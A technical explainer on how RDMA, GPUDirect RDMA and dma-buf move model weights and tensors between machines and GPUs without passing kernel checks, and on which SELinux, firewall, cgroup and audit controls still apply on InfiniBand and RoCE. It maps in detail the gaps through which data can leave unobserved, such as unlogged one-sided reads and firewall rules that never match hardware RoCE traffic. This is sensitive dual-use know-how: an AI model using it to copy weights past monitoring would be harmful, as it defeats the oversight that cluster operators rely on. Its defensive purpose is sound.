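# Kernel-bypass data transfers and operating system access control: RDMA, GPUDirect and links between accelerators

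## How can data leave a machine without the kernel seeing it?

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets a network card read or write another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor or operating system. Supercomputers and storage systems have long relied on it. Clusters that train and serve AI models now depend on it too, because the machines running a model must constantly exchange weights (the model's learned numbers), gradients (the corrections computed during training) and activations (intermediate results) at very high rates.

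Kernel bypass makes RDMA fast but also awkward to police. The kernel, the core of an operating system, normally controls programs' access to hardware. A program must make a system call to read a file or send a packet, and the kernel can block the request. Access rules such as SELinux's, host firewalls and audit logs all work inside the kernel. An RDMA program makes system calls to set up a connection but can then move data without any.

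### A labelled file sent over TCP

In an ordinary transfer, the kernel is involved from start to finish and applies two layers of access rules. Under discretionary access control, as GitHub's *Introduction to SELinux* (2023) explains, the owner of a file decides who else may use it. Under mandatory access control, an administrator rather than the owner writes the rules, the operating system enforces them, and users and their programs cannot relax them. Packt's *SELinux System Administration* gives an example in which the root user, who can do anything on most Linux machines, gets "Permission denied" when trying to read the password file and again when trying to loosen its permissions.

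SELinux, the best-known mandatory access control system for Linux, controls access by comparing labels. A label is a tag on a process, file, socket or other object, and its most important part is usually the type. *The SELinux Notebook* calls the method type enforcement, in which every process and object has a type and the policy sets out what each type of process may do to each type of object. For example, a file of model weights might have the type weights_t and the training program might run as trainer_t (both names are made up). When the program tries to read the file, the kernel first checks the ordinary owner permissions. If those allow the read, the kernel passes the two labels to a component called the security server, which decides according to the policy, as *SELinux Architectural Overview* describes. The security server denies the read unless a rule allows it.

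This question comes up in the kernel's code at the hooks of the Linux Security Modules (LSM) framework. Smalley, Fraser and Vance's *Linux Security Modules* recounts that the US National Security Agency presented SELinux to kernel developers in March 2001, and that Linus Torvalds replied by describing a general framework he would be willing to consider instead. The LSM framework entered the mainstream kernel in December 2003. It adds a field for security information to the kernel's records of processes, files, sockets and packets, and it adds calls to hook functions at critical points. At an access-control hook, the kernel calls each installed security module in turn, and in the Linux kernel source the first refusal normally determines the result.

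When a program sends the weights file out over TCP, opening the file first triggers the inode_permission and file_open hooks. Each read then triggers file_permission, partly so that a module can recheck access in case the policy has changed since the file was opened. Next, creating a socket triggers socket_create, connecting it triggers socket_connect, and each send triggers socket_sendmsg. The kernel copies the data into its own buffers, wraps it in packets and passes them through the host firewall, which can drop them. If the receiving machine also runs Linux, its kernel can check the transfer too. Linux kernel documentation's *Linux Security Module Development* describes the sock_rcv_skb hook, which checks incoming packets once the kernel has matched them to a socket, and socket_recvmsg checks the receiving program's attempt to collect the data.

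These checks give the kernel many chances to refuse, but they are less thorough than they look. SELinux labels objects such as files and sockets, not the data that passes through them. Once a trainer_t process has read the file, the copy in its memory has no label showing where it came from, and the check at socket_sendmsg covers only the process and the socket. SELinux therefore keeps the weights on the machine by denying network access to any process that may read them, or by restricting which sockets and ports such a process may use.

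Memory-mapped files are also a documented exception. A program can ask the kernel to map a file into its address space and then read it with ordinary memory instructions. The kernel checks the mapping request through a hook named mmap_file, but file_permission does not cover the reads that follow. Linux therefore already let a program get permission once and then read without further checks, and RDMA does something similar with a network connection.

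### The price of asking every time

Engineers designed RDMA for speed, not to escape access control. When a program sends data over TCP, the kernel copies the data and passes it through several layers of software. When packets arrive, the network card interrupts the processor, which may have to switch from the running program into the kernel. *Joyride* (Du and Nikolaev, 2025) reports that a single Linux process reached less than 25 Gbps on recent AMD servers with 100 Gbps cards, and that filling the link took four to eight processor cores.

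A 100 Gbps link can carry more than 8 million standard 1,500-byte packets a second, which leaves about 120 nanoseconds to handle each one. At 400 Gbps, that falls to 30 nanoseconds. Linux eases this limit by handling packets in batches, but Du and Nikolaev still needed at least four cores. They are arguing for a replacement for Linux's network software, and a carefully tuned machine might do better than theirs. But the gap is real, since one core came close to the full rate of the link when the kernel was bypassed.

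That last result came from using the Data Plane Development Kit (DPDK), a different form of kernel bypass that gives a program direct access to the card's packet queues. DPDK removes the system call and the interrupt for each packet, but the program still has to handle the packets. *Beyond UDP* (2026), a paper on software-defined radio, counts five crossings of the memory bus for each byte under the ordinary kernel path and three under this kind of bypass, because the program still has to assemble the packets into one continuous block. DPDK also takes the network interface away from the operating system's network stack and the tools built around it, so security tools can miss traffic even without RDMA.

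With RDMA, the network card also handles packet assembly. It splits a message into packets, and the card at the other end writes the contents straight into the receiving program's memory. *Swift* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes RDMA as reaching up to 400 Gbps with a latency of a few microseconds and very little load on the processor.

### One RDMA write, step by step

On Linux, RDMA programs normally use a library called libibverbs, whose operations are called verbs. Kim, Park and Kim (2025), in *Noisy Neighbor*, divide these into control verbs, which set up the resources, and data verbs, which move the bytes. Kernel-bypass transfers in general can be divided the same way, into a control path, which consists of the operations that prepare a transfer, and a data path, which consists of the transfers themselves.

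Suppose a program on machine A writes a block of weights into the memory of machine B. Programs on both machines carry out the first five steps.

1. Open the device. The program opens a device file such as /dev/infiniband/uverbs0, and later set-up commands go to the kernel through it. The program also gets some of the card's hardware registers mapped into its own memory, which matters at step 7. These are system calls, and slow ones: Zhang and colleagues timed the opening at 22.9 milliseconds with the unmodified library.

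2. Create a protection domain. This is a group of connections and memory ranges that may work together; the card refuses combinations that cross its boundary. System call.

3. Register memory. The program names a range of its own memory and the permissions it wants to attach, such as remote read or remote write. The kernel checks the range and pins it, so that the data stays at the same physical address, and the card receives a table for translating addresses. The result is a memory region with two keys. The local key is for the machine's own card. The remote key, or rkey, is the number that another machine must present to reach the region. A registers the block of weights, and B registers an empty buffer with remote write permission. System call. (With suitable drivers the range can lie in the memory of a GPU.)

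4. Create the queues. A queue pair consists of a send queue and a receive queue and forms one end of a connection, roughly as a socket does in ordinary networking. A completion queue, which the program creates first, is where the card reports finished work. System calls.

5. Connect. The two programs exchange their queue pair numbers and network addresses, often over an ordinary TCP socket, and B's program also sends the address and rkey of its buffer. Each program then moves its queue pair through a series of states until it is ready. System calls, and on InfiniBand also the moment when SELinux can check which network partition the queue pair is joining.

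6. Post the request. A's program writes a short entry into its send queue: write this many bytes, from this local address, to that remote address, with this rkey. The queue sits in memory that the program can write to directly. No system call.

7. Notify the card. The program writes to one of the registers that it mapped at step 1, known as a doorbell. No system call.

8. Send. A's card picks up the request, fetches the weights from memory by itself, cuts them into packets and transmits them. A's kernel takes no part.

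9. Place the data. B's card checks the rkey, the address range and the permissions, and writes the weights into the buffer. B's kernel takes no part, and B's processor need not notice.

10. Collect the result. A's card adds an entry to the completion queue, and A's program finds it by looking there. No system call, unless the program prefers to sleep until the card has something to report, in which case the kernel wakes it.

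The Linux kernel documentation's *Userspace verbs access* makes the same distinction. Resource management, the "slow path", goes through the device file. The "fast path" typically consists of writes to mapped hardware registers, with no system call. The kernel keeps track of everything a process creates through the device file, so it can clean up when the process exits and stop one process from accessing another's resources. It also limits how much memory an unprivileged process may pin.

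The library can't enforce the missing check, because it runs inside the program's own process and the program can avoid it. A normal program calls the library for every post, but the Linux manual page *mlx5dv(7)* documents an interface to one family of network cards that lets applications skip the library's data path for better performance.

### What the other side learns

The write above is a one-sided operation because only A's program acts during the transfer. In a two-sided operation, the receiving program must post a buffer in advance. NVIDIA's *RDMA-aware Networks Programming Guide* specifies what each kind reveals to the remote machine.

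| Operation | Who chooses the remote address | What remote software learns |
|---|---|---|
| Send (two-sided) | The receiving program | That a message has arrived, with an optional 4-byte value |
| RDMA write | The requester | Nothing |
| RDMA write with immediate | The requester | That a write has arrived, with a 4-byte value |
| RDMA read | The requester | Nothing |
| Atomic operation on a 64-bit number | The requester | Nothing |

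A two-sided send also bypasses the kernel. The receiving program gets a notice through its completion queue. The notice is useful if the program wants to keep its own log of what it receives, but it makes hardly any difference to SELinux.

The read deserves more attention than the write because it lets data leave B without any software on B acting. If B's program has registered a region with remote read permission and given A the rkey, A can read the contents at any time, and B's card answers the request by itself. A monitor that watches B's processes for suspicious activity will not detect the transfer. The last event it could have detected was the registration, which may have happened hours earlier.

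*The Computer System Trail* (2026) points out that an RDMA card handling one-sided operations cannot interpret the content of a request, so the client has to work out the exact memory addresses itself. A file server receives a request for a named file and can decide whether to grant it, but an RDMA card receives an address, a length and a key, and it handles the request the same way whether the bytes at that address are model weights or zeros.

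### InfiniBand and RoCE

Two network technologies carry most of this traffic, and programs use the same verbs on both. InfiniBand is a complete network built for RDMA, with its own cards, switches and addressing. A central program, the subnet manager, discovers the network's layout, gives each port an address and sets the routes in the switches. It also assigns partition keys, 16-bit numbers that divide the network into groups much as virtual LANs divide an Ethernet. On each link, a sender transmits only when the receiver has granted it credit, so switches do not drop packets for lack of buffer space.

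RoCE, short for RDMA over Converged Ethernet, keeps the RDMA operations and runs them over Ethernet. Version 2 puts them inside UDP/IP packets, which ordinary routers can forward. Ethernet switches may drop packets when they are full, so RoCE networks commonly use an extra mechanism, Priority Flow Control, that tells senders to pause. (A third technology, iWARP, runs RDMA over TCP. NVIDIA rates it below RoCE on speed and processor load, though NVIDIA sells RoCE hardware.)

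The choice between InfiniBand and RoCE changes who else might be able to enforce access control. An InfiniBand network has a central authority outside the hosts, while a RoCE network has Ethernet switches and IP addresses, which network administrators already know how to filter. The host's own firewall can't filter RoCE v2 traffic, even though the packets are UDP on the wire, because the card builds and consumes them itself and they don't pass through the part of the kernel where the firewall works.

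The same shift makes encryption harder. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) notes that RoCE v2 has no direct support for encryption, which leaves both headers and contents exposed on the network. A program can still encrypt a buffer before it posts the request, and TLS, the encryption used for web traffic, usually runs in a library outside the kernel. *The Computer System Trail* therefore overstates the problem when it says that the kernel's absence rules out protections such as TLS. But encrypting in software requires the processor to touch every byte, which is the work RDMA was meant to save, so some cards encrypt data in hardware, for example with Google's PSP protocol.

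### Permission at the start

The kernel authorises the control path but is not involved in the data path. To set up a transfer, a program still has to open the device file, and SELinux can refuse that like any other file access. *RoCE BALBOA* describes a bypass of every security feature and access control mechanism in the operating system, which is right for the data path but goes too far for the control path.

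The network card still checks transfers that bypass the kernel. NVIDIA's *DOCA RDMA Verbs* describes the protection domain as a security boundary that the hardware enforces between applications sharing a card. The card checks each incoming write against the memory region's rkey and permissions. The kernel also controls registration, so a program cannot simply register memory that belongs to another process.

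The card's checks are also discretionary, because the program that owns the memory chooses the protection domain, sets the permissions and decides who gets the rkey. None of the numbers that the card compares represents an administrator's rule that trainer_t may read weights_t but may not send anything outside the cluster. This may not matter much if the program is trustworthy and free of bugs, but mandatory access control exists for programs that are not.

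Even on the control path, the kernel checks fairly little. According to *MTRDMA* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), it passes set-up commands through without inspecting them: it records that a process has created a queue pair, but the standard kernel has no hook that would let a security module approve or refuse each one.

After that approval, a program can send a large amount of data without another check. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Zhang and colleagues report that establishing a connection typically takes 15 to 35 milliseconds. At 400 Gbps, the model then crosses the link in about 2.8 seconds. NVIDIA's guide gives a maximum message size of one gigabyte, so the program can send the model with about 140 posted requests, none of which is a system call. A TCP program that sent one megabyte at a time would pass the socket_sendmsg hook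 140,000 times. If an administrator tightened the policy halfway through, a security module could refuse the next TCP send, but it would have no such opportunity to refuse the rest of the RDMA transfer. The kernel could still destroy the queue pair if something prompted it to.

Putting a system call back into every transfer would restore the check but reduce performance. KRCore, a research system that shares queue pairs held inside the kernel, requires programs to make system calls to exchange data, though it was designed for faster connection set-up, not security. Zhang and colleagues, whose design competes with KRCore, cite the KRCore paper for a loss of up to 75% in data path performance.

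## What can SELinux, the host firewall and the audit log still control?

SELinux can refuse an RDMA connection on InfiniBand before any data moves and cut off one that is already running. The check depends on an administrator having written suitable rules, and Linux skips it for RoCE.

### Labels for partitions and ports

The InfiniBand check came from Mellanox, the network card maker that NVIDIA later bought. Daniel Jurgens (2016) presented the design at an industry workshop in *InfiniBand SELinux Support* and hoped to submit it for kernel 4.7. The work took a year longer and went through seven versions. Jurgens (2017) explained why he had built the check around partitions in *SELinux support for Infiniband RDMA*, the message that accompanied the last version.

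SELinux controls TCP traffic partly through labels on sockets and port numbers, and an RDMA queue pair has neither. On InfiniBand, every queue pair belongs to a partition. The card tags each outgoing packet with the partition's key, and a queue pair can receive only packets that carry the same key. If the kernel controls which programs may join which partition, the hardware enforces that decision on every later packet without slowing the data path.

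Jurgens therefore gave SELinux two new kinds of object to label, one of which is the partition key. Each label applies to a key, or a range of keys, on a particular subnet, because the same key number may stand for different groups on different subnets. *Infiniband Statements*, a reference page for one of SELinux's policy languages, gives an example that labels keys 0 to 0x10 on the subnet fe80::. A process needs the "access" permission to use a labelled key.

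The other new object is the port, which SELinux identifies by device name and port number. Its permission is "manage_subnet". Subnet manager software configures the network through a privileged interface on each port. A program with unrestricted use of that interface could try to change the partitions themselves, which would make the rules on partition keys largely ineffective. Management packets do pass through the kernel, so the kernel can block them individually. It caches SELinux's decision instead of requesting a new one for each packet, and updates the cached decision when the policy changes.

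The workshop slides include this sample rule:

```
allow staff_t staff_allowed_pkey_t:infiniband_pkey access;
```

An SELinux rule can let a process of type staff_t use any InfiniBand partition whose key has the type staff_allowed_pkey_t. A separate line gives that type to key 0x8001. An AI cluster could do the same by labeling the training network's key cluster_pkey_t (a made-up name) and allowing the training program's type, trainer_t, to use only that key. The program could then make RDMA connections over InfiniBand only to machines in the training partition.

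SELinux controls whether a program may join a partition, which places a mandatory limit on where its data may go. The rkeys and protection domains in the card can't provide such a limit because the program controls them itself. The subnet manager sets which machines are in the partition, and switches can help enforce the boundary. The limit is coarse because SELinux does not distinguish between machines inside the partition and has no information about which file the data came from.

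For the demonstration, Jurgens used two roles and four partitions: one open to both roles, one for staff, one for administrators and one closed to both. When an administrator's process tried to connect to a staff process over the staff partition, the administrator's side got a permission error, while the staff side saw only a failed connection. SELinux on each machine checks its own end, so a denial on either machine is enough to block a connection on a given partition. Someone investigating the failure may therefore have to look at the other machine's log to find the reason.

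### From set-up to revocation

According to the kernel source file that carries out the check (copyright Mellanox, 2016), the kernel attaches a security label to a queue pair when a program creates it. SELinux copies this label from the process and normally blocks nothing at this stage.

SELinux makes the decision when the program configures the queue pair. The program specifies a port and a position in that port's table of partition keys. The kernel looks up the key and the subnet, then passes them to the ib_pkey_access hook with the queue pair's label. If SELinux refuses, the kernel returns an error to the program without passing the request to the card's driver. A new queue pair can't send anything until the program has configured it, so SELinux can refuse access before any data is sent.

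InfiniBand lets a program name an alternate path for a connection to use if the first one fails, and the kernel checks the partition on that path too. If several processes hold the same queue pair, each of them needs permission. If a program later moves its queue pair to another port or partition, the kernel repeats the check.

The kernel also keeps lists of which queue pairs use which keys. When the administrator changes the policy, or the subnet manager changes a port's keys, the kernel uses these lists to recheck permissions. It moves any queue pair that no longer has permission into an error state, which stops its transfers, and reports a fatal event to the program. An administrator on an InfiniBand network can therefore stop a transfer in progress by changing the policy, even though SELinux can't check each RDMA request.

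This is of limited use for two reasons. Even a large model can cross a fast link within seconds, so the transfer will usually be over before anyone has loaded a new policy. The second check also covers only the partition rule. If the administrator removed trainer_t's permission to read weights_t files, the kernel would refuse the next attempt to read one, but the queue pair would stay up because trainer_t would still have access to its partition. The program could still send any weights it had already loaded into registered memory.

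Keeping the lists correct was also fiddly. The Linux kernel's history for this file has four corrections from February and March 2020 alone, including one to make sure that a change of partition key was not lost.

The check does not cover programs that reach the card without using verbs. *SELinux Support in HFI1 and PSM2* (Dalessandro, 2018) described this problem for Intel's Omni-Path network cards, whose preferred library, PSM, did not use verbs. On those cards, SELinux covered verbs traffic, which already went through the kernel and so needed the check less than PSM traffic, which could bypass the kernel. Intel planned to use the job key, another number in each packet, to stand for the partition. The kernel would choose the key and the card would compare it when a packet arrived, so the data could still bypass the kernel.

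Dalessandro also joked to the audience that switching off SELinux had always been the first thing he did on almost any system. A cluster whose administrators do the same has none of these protections.

### What the default policy allows

The standard SELinux policy labels the default partition key, because every InfiniBand network has one. It leaves all other keys unlabelled, because they differ from site to site, so an administrator who installs it gets less control than the mechanism could offer. Paul Moore (2017) quoted Jurgens's summary of these rules in *RFE*, where he asked Red Hat's policy team to bring them to Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7.

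Staff users and system administrators may use the default key and any unlabelled key. System administrators may also manage the subnet through unlabelled ports, and all ports start unlabelled. The kernel's type, kernel_t, may use every key and manage every port because it has to handle management traffic and configure the cards. Red Hat released the change in April 2018.

These rules therefore control which users may use InfiniBand, but not which partitions those users may join. A staff user can join any partition that the machine belongs to until the administrator labels that partition's key. Many Linux distributions also run ordinary users' programs in an "unconfined" domain, which SELinux barely restricts. To get the protection described above, an administrator would have to give the training program its own confined type, label the cluster's keys and write the allow rules.

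The kernel must also include the feature. Since 2018, the CONFIG_SECURITY_INFINIBAND option has let whoever builds the kernel leave out the InfiniBand security code.

### Why the check skips RoCE

At first the kernel ran the partition check on every RDMA device. This broke iWARP, which runs RDMA over TCP. iWARP has no partition keys, so the kernel's key lookup failed and programs could not configure their queue pairs. An engineer at Chelsio, which makes iWARP cards, reported the fault.

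The fix in *IB/core* (Jurgens, 2017) entered the kernel on 1 December 2017. When a program creates a queue pair on a device with no InfiniBand ports, the kernel now attaches no security label, and later steps skip the check because the label is missing. According to the commit message, the only enforcement mechanism available "for now" is specific to InfiniBand.

RoCE did not have the iWARP fault. In the discussion of an earlier draft, Jurgens said that RoCE devices had a valid table of partition keys, and that skipping the check would spare them its overhead. The saving can't have been large, because the check runs only during set-up. In that exchange, the developers argued mostly about cards with one InfiniBand port and one Ethernet port, and nobody objected that RoCE would lose its mandatory access control.

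Cards that mix InfiniBand and RoCE ports are an exception. If any port on a device is an InfiniBand port, the kernel gives a security label to all the device's queue pairs, because a program might later move one of them to that port. Whether SELinux checks a RoCE connection can therefore depend on the type of the card's other port. Jurgens named the ConnectX-3 as a card that could have both types. One maintainer wanted to ban such combinations, but a user replied that his RDMA cluster relied on mixed cards throughout.

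The exemption that was to apply "for now" has remained in place for years. The Linux kernel's history, up to the 7.0 series, lists only two changes to the file after June 2021. Both date from February 2026 and concern how the code allocates memory.

Removing the exemption would not help much, because a RoCE network has no subnet manager to assign partitions, and RoCE cards normally offer only a default partition key. SELinux could therefore control whether a program may use RoCE, but not which machines it may reach. A more useful rule would label the remote IP address, the virtual LAN or something else that RoCE does have, but Linux has no hook that checks either of those two when a program configures a RoCE queue pair.

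### Controls that work on both networks

Linux has other ways to restrict RDMA that don't depend on partitions. These controls apply to both RoCE and InfiniBand, but they mostly limit whether a program can use the hardware and how many resources it can take.

A program can't use an RDMA card through verbs unless it can open the card's device file, such as /dev/infiniband/uverbs0. By default the kernel gives every user read and write permission on this file, so ordinary file permissions block nobody until an administrator tightens them. SELinux can also refuse access based on the file's type label, which is its clearest opportunity to stop RoCE. Container software normally hides the device until an administrator makes it available.

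SELinux can allow some numbered device commands (ioctls) and refuse others, but the main verbs interface uses one command number for many operations and puts the details in the body of the request, so a rule based on the number can't let a program register memory while stopping it from creating a queue pair. A 2026 proposal would add a hook for commands sent to a device's firmware, which is a different part of the control path.

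Linux control groups (cgroups) let an administrator limit the resources that a set of processes may use, including RDMA resources. The Linux kernel documentation's *RDMA Controller* lists two limits for each RDMA device. `hca_handle` caps how many times the processes may have the device open, and `hca_object` caps how many objects, such as queue pairs and memory regions, they may create on it. If a program queries the device's capacity, the kernel reports the administrator's limit when it is lower than the hardware's.

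These limits stop one job from using up card resources that other jobs need. A limit of zero would also keep a job off the card. But the cgroup doesn't limit how much data passes through the objects a job is allowed to create, so a job with one queue pair and one memory region can send a whole model.

**Network namespaces.** A network namespace gives a group of processes its own network interfaces, addresses and firewall rules, and containers rely on this to separate their traffic. By default, however, Linux uses a shared mode for RDMA, in which processes in every namespace can use the RDMA devices. A container with no ordinary network interface may therefore still have a working RDMA path if it has the device file. In exclusive mode, each device belongs to one namespace, and the kernel refuses to open it for processes in any other.

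By default, recent kernels let an unprivileged process lock only 8 megabytes of memory. This limit protects the machine from running out of memory, but it does little to stop data from leaving. A program could send a 140-gigabyte model by refilling an 8-megabyte buffer about 17,000 times, without registering the buffer with the card again.

Clusters often raise or remove the memory limit because training programs register very large buffers. A process with the ipc_lock privilege can also exceed the limit, and SELinux controls which types may use that privilege. Moore found that the test program for the InfiniBand rules needed ipc_lock. An administrator who writes a policy for a confined training program may have to grant it too, which would also lift the memory limit for that program.

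### What the host firewall can filter

A host firewall on Linux uses netfilter, a framework that inspects packets at fixed points in the kernel's network code. The firewall can't filter hardware RoCE packets because they don't reach those points.

Software RoCE and SMC-R behave differently. Software RoCE is a Linux driver that imitates a RoCE card and sends its packets through an ordinary network interface. SMC-R lets unmodified TCP programs use RDMA by opening a TCP connection, then switching the data transfer to RoCE.

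| Path | SELinux partition check | SELinux check on each send | Host firewall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | No | Yes | Filters all packets |
| InfiniBand through verbs | Yes, during set-up | No | Can't filter the data |
| Hardware RoCE | No | No | Can't filter the data |
| Software RoCE | No | No | Filters all packets |
| SMC-R on Linux | No | Yes | Filters the TCP packets only |

RoCE v2 uses UDP port 4791, so an administrator might add a host firewall rule that drops all traffic to that port. With a hardware card, the rule would match nothing, and its packet counter would stay at zero while the card sent data at full speed. A firewall elsewhere on the network could still block the port, because the data crosses the wire as ordinary UDP packets.

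Packet capture has the same gap. Tools such as tcpdump usually receive copies of packets from the kernel's network interfaces, so hardware RoCE traffic doesn't appear. Some cards, including NVIDIA's, can copy the traffic to a capture program, which is useful for finding faults. But using this for permanent monitoring at hundreds of gigabits per second would put back on the processor the load that RDMA was meant to remove.

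The firewall may still be able to interfere with set-up. Many programs exchange queue pair numbers and rkeys over TCP, and a firewall rule can block that connection. This stops programs that have no other way to exchange these values, but two programs designed to get around the rule can pass the few numbers they need through any other channel they share, such as a file system.

With software RoCE, the same rule for port 4791 would work. The driver builds each packet in the kernel and sends it through the normal IP code, where netfilter can drop it and tcpdump can see it. The program also makes a system call to tell the driver about new work. Software RoCE therefore doesn't bypass the kernel, although programs use it through the same verbs. Developers mainly use it to test RDMA programs without buying RDMA cards. An administrator who tests firewall rules on software RoCE could easily conclude,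 wrongly, that they would also work on the production cluster.

### Labels on packets

SELinux can also attach labels to IP packets, and the kernel can use these labels to control traffic between labelled processes. The three main methods all depend on the kernel handling the packet.

With secmark, the firewall labels the kernel's record of a packet according to its addresses and ports, and SELinux then checks whether the process may send or receive packets with that label. Secmark cannot label a packet that the RDMA card builds, because the kernel has no record of it.

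CIPSO puts a security level in the IP packet header, where the receiving machine can read it. The network card writes the headers of RoCE packets and leaves this field out. Labelled IPsec associates a security label with an encrypted connection between two machines. The kernel's IPsec code normally handles the packets on that connection, but hardware RoCE traffic bypasses that code.

An administrator can configure a machine to reject unlabelled TCP packets, but this does not stop unlabelled RoCE traffic. The receiving card makes its own checks, then passes the data straight into memory without consulting the kernel's labelling rules. A site that uses packet labels to keep two levels of data apart therefore can't rely on them for RoCE traffic.

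Software RoCE only partly restores packet labelling. Secmark can mark the packets, but they come from a socket that the kernel driver owns. That socket would have the kernel's label, so an SELinux rule about trainer_t would not apply to the packets.

### SMC-R

IBM's SMC-R protocol shows how much a firewall can do when it controls the start of a connection but not the data. The internet specification RFC 7609, *IBM's Shared Memory Communications over RDMA* (Fox, 2015), describes the protocol.

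The connection begins with the usual TCP handshake, in which each machine adds a TCP option to show that it supports SMC-R. If both do, they use the TCP connection to exchange queue pair numbers, rkeys and buffer addresses. They then send the program's data by RDMA writes. The TCP connection stays open but does not carry that data.

Firewall rules that control who may connect to whom still work, because they act on the handshake. Fox acknowledges that rules inspecting an established connection stop working, because the data no longer travels in the TCP stream. Intrusion detection can likewise monitor connections being made but has no packets to examine afterwards. IPsec doesn't work with SMC-R, so connections that require IPsec must stay on TCP. TLS still works, because it encrypts the data before SMC-R handles it.

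Routers can forward RoCE v2, so a firewall between networks is now at least possible for versions of SMC-R that use it. Traffic on the original RoCE couldn't leave its own virtual LAN, which is why Fox says that nobody can place a network firewall between two SMC-R machines.

On Linux, SELinux keeps more control over SMC-R than the firewall does. The SMC-R code is part of the kernel, and programs use it through ordinary socket calls. Each send still triggers the socket_sendmsg hook, so SELinux can refuse it before the data leaves by RDMA. SMC-R shows that RDMA and kernel checks can be combined, although every send then requires a system call.

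An administrator can also keep chosen connections on TCP. Alibaba Cloud describes how to do this on its version of Linux with BPF, which allows small programs to be loaded into the kernel. The administrator can turn on SMC-R for a network namespace or a single process, then use BPF policies to control which connections negotiate it. If negotiation fails, the connection stays on TCP, where the firewall can inspect every packet. Keeping sensitive data on TCP seems a sensible default, at least where the connection doesn't need RDMA speeds.

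The TCP connection also provides a crude way to stop a transfer. According to Fox, a machine that receives a TCP reset also shuts down the matching SMC-R connection. A firewall that can send resets could therefore end a connection whose data it can't see. This method doesn't work for programs that use verbs directly, even if they exchanged their set-up details over TCP.

### What the audit log can record

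The Linux audit system records kernel events, including selected system calls and SELinux decisions, so it can produce a decent record of the control path. For example, an administrator can log the time, user and process whenever a program opens the RDMA device file.

For InfiniBand, Jurgens included the partition key and port details in SELinux's audit messages, so each logged refusal shows what the program tried to use. SELinux normally logs only refusals, but a policy can make it log permitted accesses too. A site could then record each time trainer_t joined a partition. RoCE has no partition decision to log, so the record would have to rely on the device file and the set-up system calls.

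RDMA data transfers leave no matching entries in the audit log. In *Securing RDMA for High-Performance Datacenter Storage Systems*, Kornfeld Simpson, Szekeres and colleagues (2020) list "unauditable data-accesses" among the problems that RDMA brings to storage. They examined recent research systems and argued that designers should deal with such problems while the systems were still prototypes.

In a conventional storage server, software looks up each record a client requests, so it can log who asked for what. With a one-sided read, no software runs on the server to log the access. If someone later asks which clients read a particular record, the server may have a list of clients that held the rkey but no list of what they read.

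Logging on the client would not fully solve this. The client's program can record which addresses it requested, but an attacker who controls that program can leave out incriminating entries. The server could restore the log by requiring clients to send it requests and returning the data itself, but this would use the processor time that one-sided reads save.

Linux's RDMA tools can help narrow an investigation by listing active queue pairs and the processes that own them. Network cards also count the bytes that each port sends and receives, so an administrator can notice that a port sent 140 gigabytes when no training job should have been running, without seeing the data. But during training, machines normally exchange so much data that a copy of the weights could be hard to pick out from the total.

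An administrator can compare the counters with the audit log to work out which processes had access to the card at the time. That may be enough to identify a suspect process, particularly if only one job was using the port. But the counters don't record which memory addresses the card read, and the log doesn't show whether the bytes were model weights, gradients or something harmless.

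## How do accelerators exchange tensors without the processor?

The RDMA transfers described so far start and end in ordinary memory, which the Linux kernel manages. In an AI cluster, most of the data worth protecting is in the memory of GPUs or other accelerators, which the vendor's driver manages. Weights, gradients and activations are tensors, or arrays of numbers. Copying a tensor into ordinary memory before each transfer would waste time, so vendors have built several ways to skip the copy.

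*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes the links that a large model typically uses. PCI Express (PCIe) connects GPUs to the processor within a machine, NVLink connects GPUs across a rack, and RDMA networks connect the racks. SELinux has a hook for joining an InfiniBand partition, but none designed for PCIe or NVLink. To control those two links, an administrator has to rely on device files, hardware settings and the vendor's own rules.

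### GPUDirect RDMA

NVIDIA's GPUDirect RDMA lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. The GPU exposes part of its memory to other devices through a window of PCIe addresses called a BAR, after the base address register that sets its position. The card reads and writes addresses in this window as it would ordinary memory.

NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA* (2026) describes how a program prepares such a transfer. The program allocates GPU memory through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its GPUs, and registers it with the network card. The kernel's usual functions for pinning memory don't work on GPU memory, so the card's driver calls NVIDIA's driver instead. NVIDIA's driver pins the memory, maps it into the window and returns the physical addresses for the card to use. The program gets an rkey as usual, and later transfers need no system call.

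A kernel module called nvidia-peermem connects the two drivers for both InfiniBand and RoCE. An administrator has to load it with root privileges, so a site that doesn't need GPUDirect RDMA can leave it unloaded.

NVIDIA's driver normally lets a process pin only GPU memory that it owns. An older method, which NVIDIA has discouraged since CUDA 6.0 but still supports, uses two tokens instead. Any process that has both tokens can map the memory without further checks by the driver. One token is a random 64-bit number, which makes it hard to guess.

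Neither method checks security labels. SELinux can stop a program from opening the device files of the GPU or the network card, but Linux has no LSM hook that runs when NVIDIA's driver pins the memory.

The size of the window limits how much GPU memory the card can reach at once. On NVIDIA's older Kepler GPUs, the smallest window is 256 MB, of which the driver reserves 32 MB. Some data centre GPUs have windows of 16 GB or more. A small window wouldn't prevent a leak, just as the limit on locked memory wouldn't, because a program could keep refilling the same buffer.

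Pinning can take milliseconds, so NVIDIA advises programs to leave memory pinned after a transfer in case they need it again. The memory then stays exposed after the transfer, and a remote machine that has the rkey can also read anything the program later puts there.

NVIDIA's driver can also withdraw access to GPU memory. When the card's driver pins the memory, it supplies a function that NVIDIA's driver can call to withdraw access. The card's driver then waits for unfinished transfers and removes its references to the memory. NVIDIA lists two occasions for this, when the program frees the memory and when the process exits early. It does not list a change in SELinux policy. Drivers can also request a persistent mapping, which has no withdrawal function.

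The nvidia-smi tool shows how much of the window is in use. An unexpected rise could be a useful warning on a machine that shouldn't be sharing GPU memory, but the figure is a total for the GPU and doesn't identify the data or the remote machine.

### Sharing a buffer as a file descriptor

Linux has its own mechanism, dma-buf, for sharing a buffer between device drivers. The driver that owns the buffer exports it, and the program receives a file descriptor, the small number a process uses to refer to an open file. The Linux kernel documentation describes the descriptor as a handle to an anonymous file, which the program can share with other drivers or processes.

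CUDA can export a range of GPU memory as a dma-buf. According to a reply in the NVIDIA Developer Forums thread *GPUDirect RDMA*, a program calls `ibv_reg_mr` to register GPU memory with the help of nvidia-peermem, or `ibv_reg_dmabuf_mr` to register a dma-buf. The dma-buf route doesn't need nvidia-peermem, so GPUDirect RDMA may still work without that module.

Dma-buf also changes who can register the memory. With nvidia-peermem, a process normally has to own memory to register it, but with dma-buf it only needs the buffer's descriptor, which another process can send it over a local socket. Suppose an administrator lets one program read the weights but not use the network card, and lets a second program use the card but not read the weights. This separation fails if the first program can pass a dma-buf to the second.

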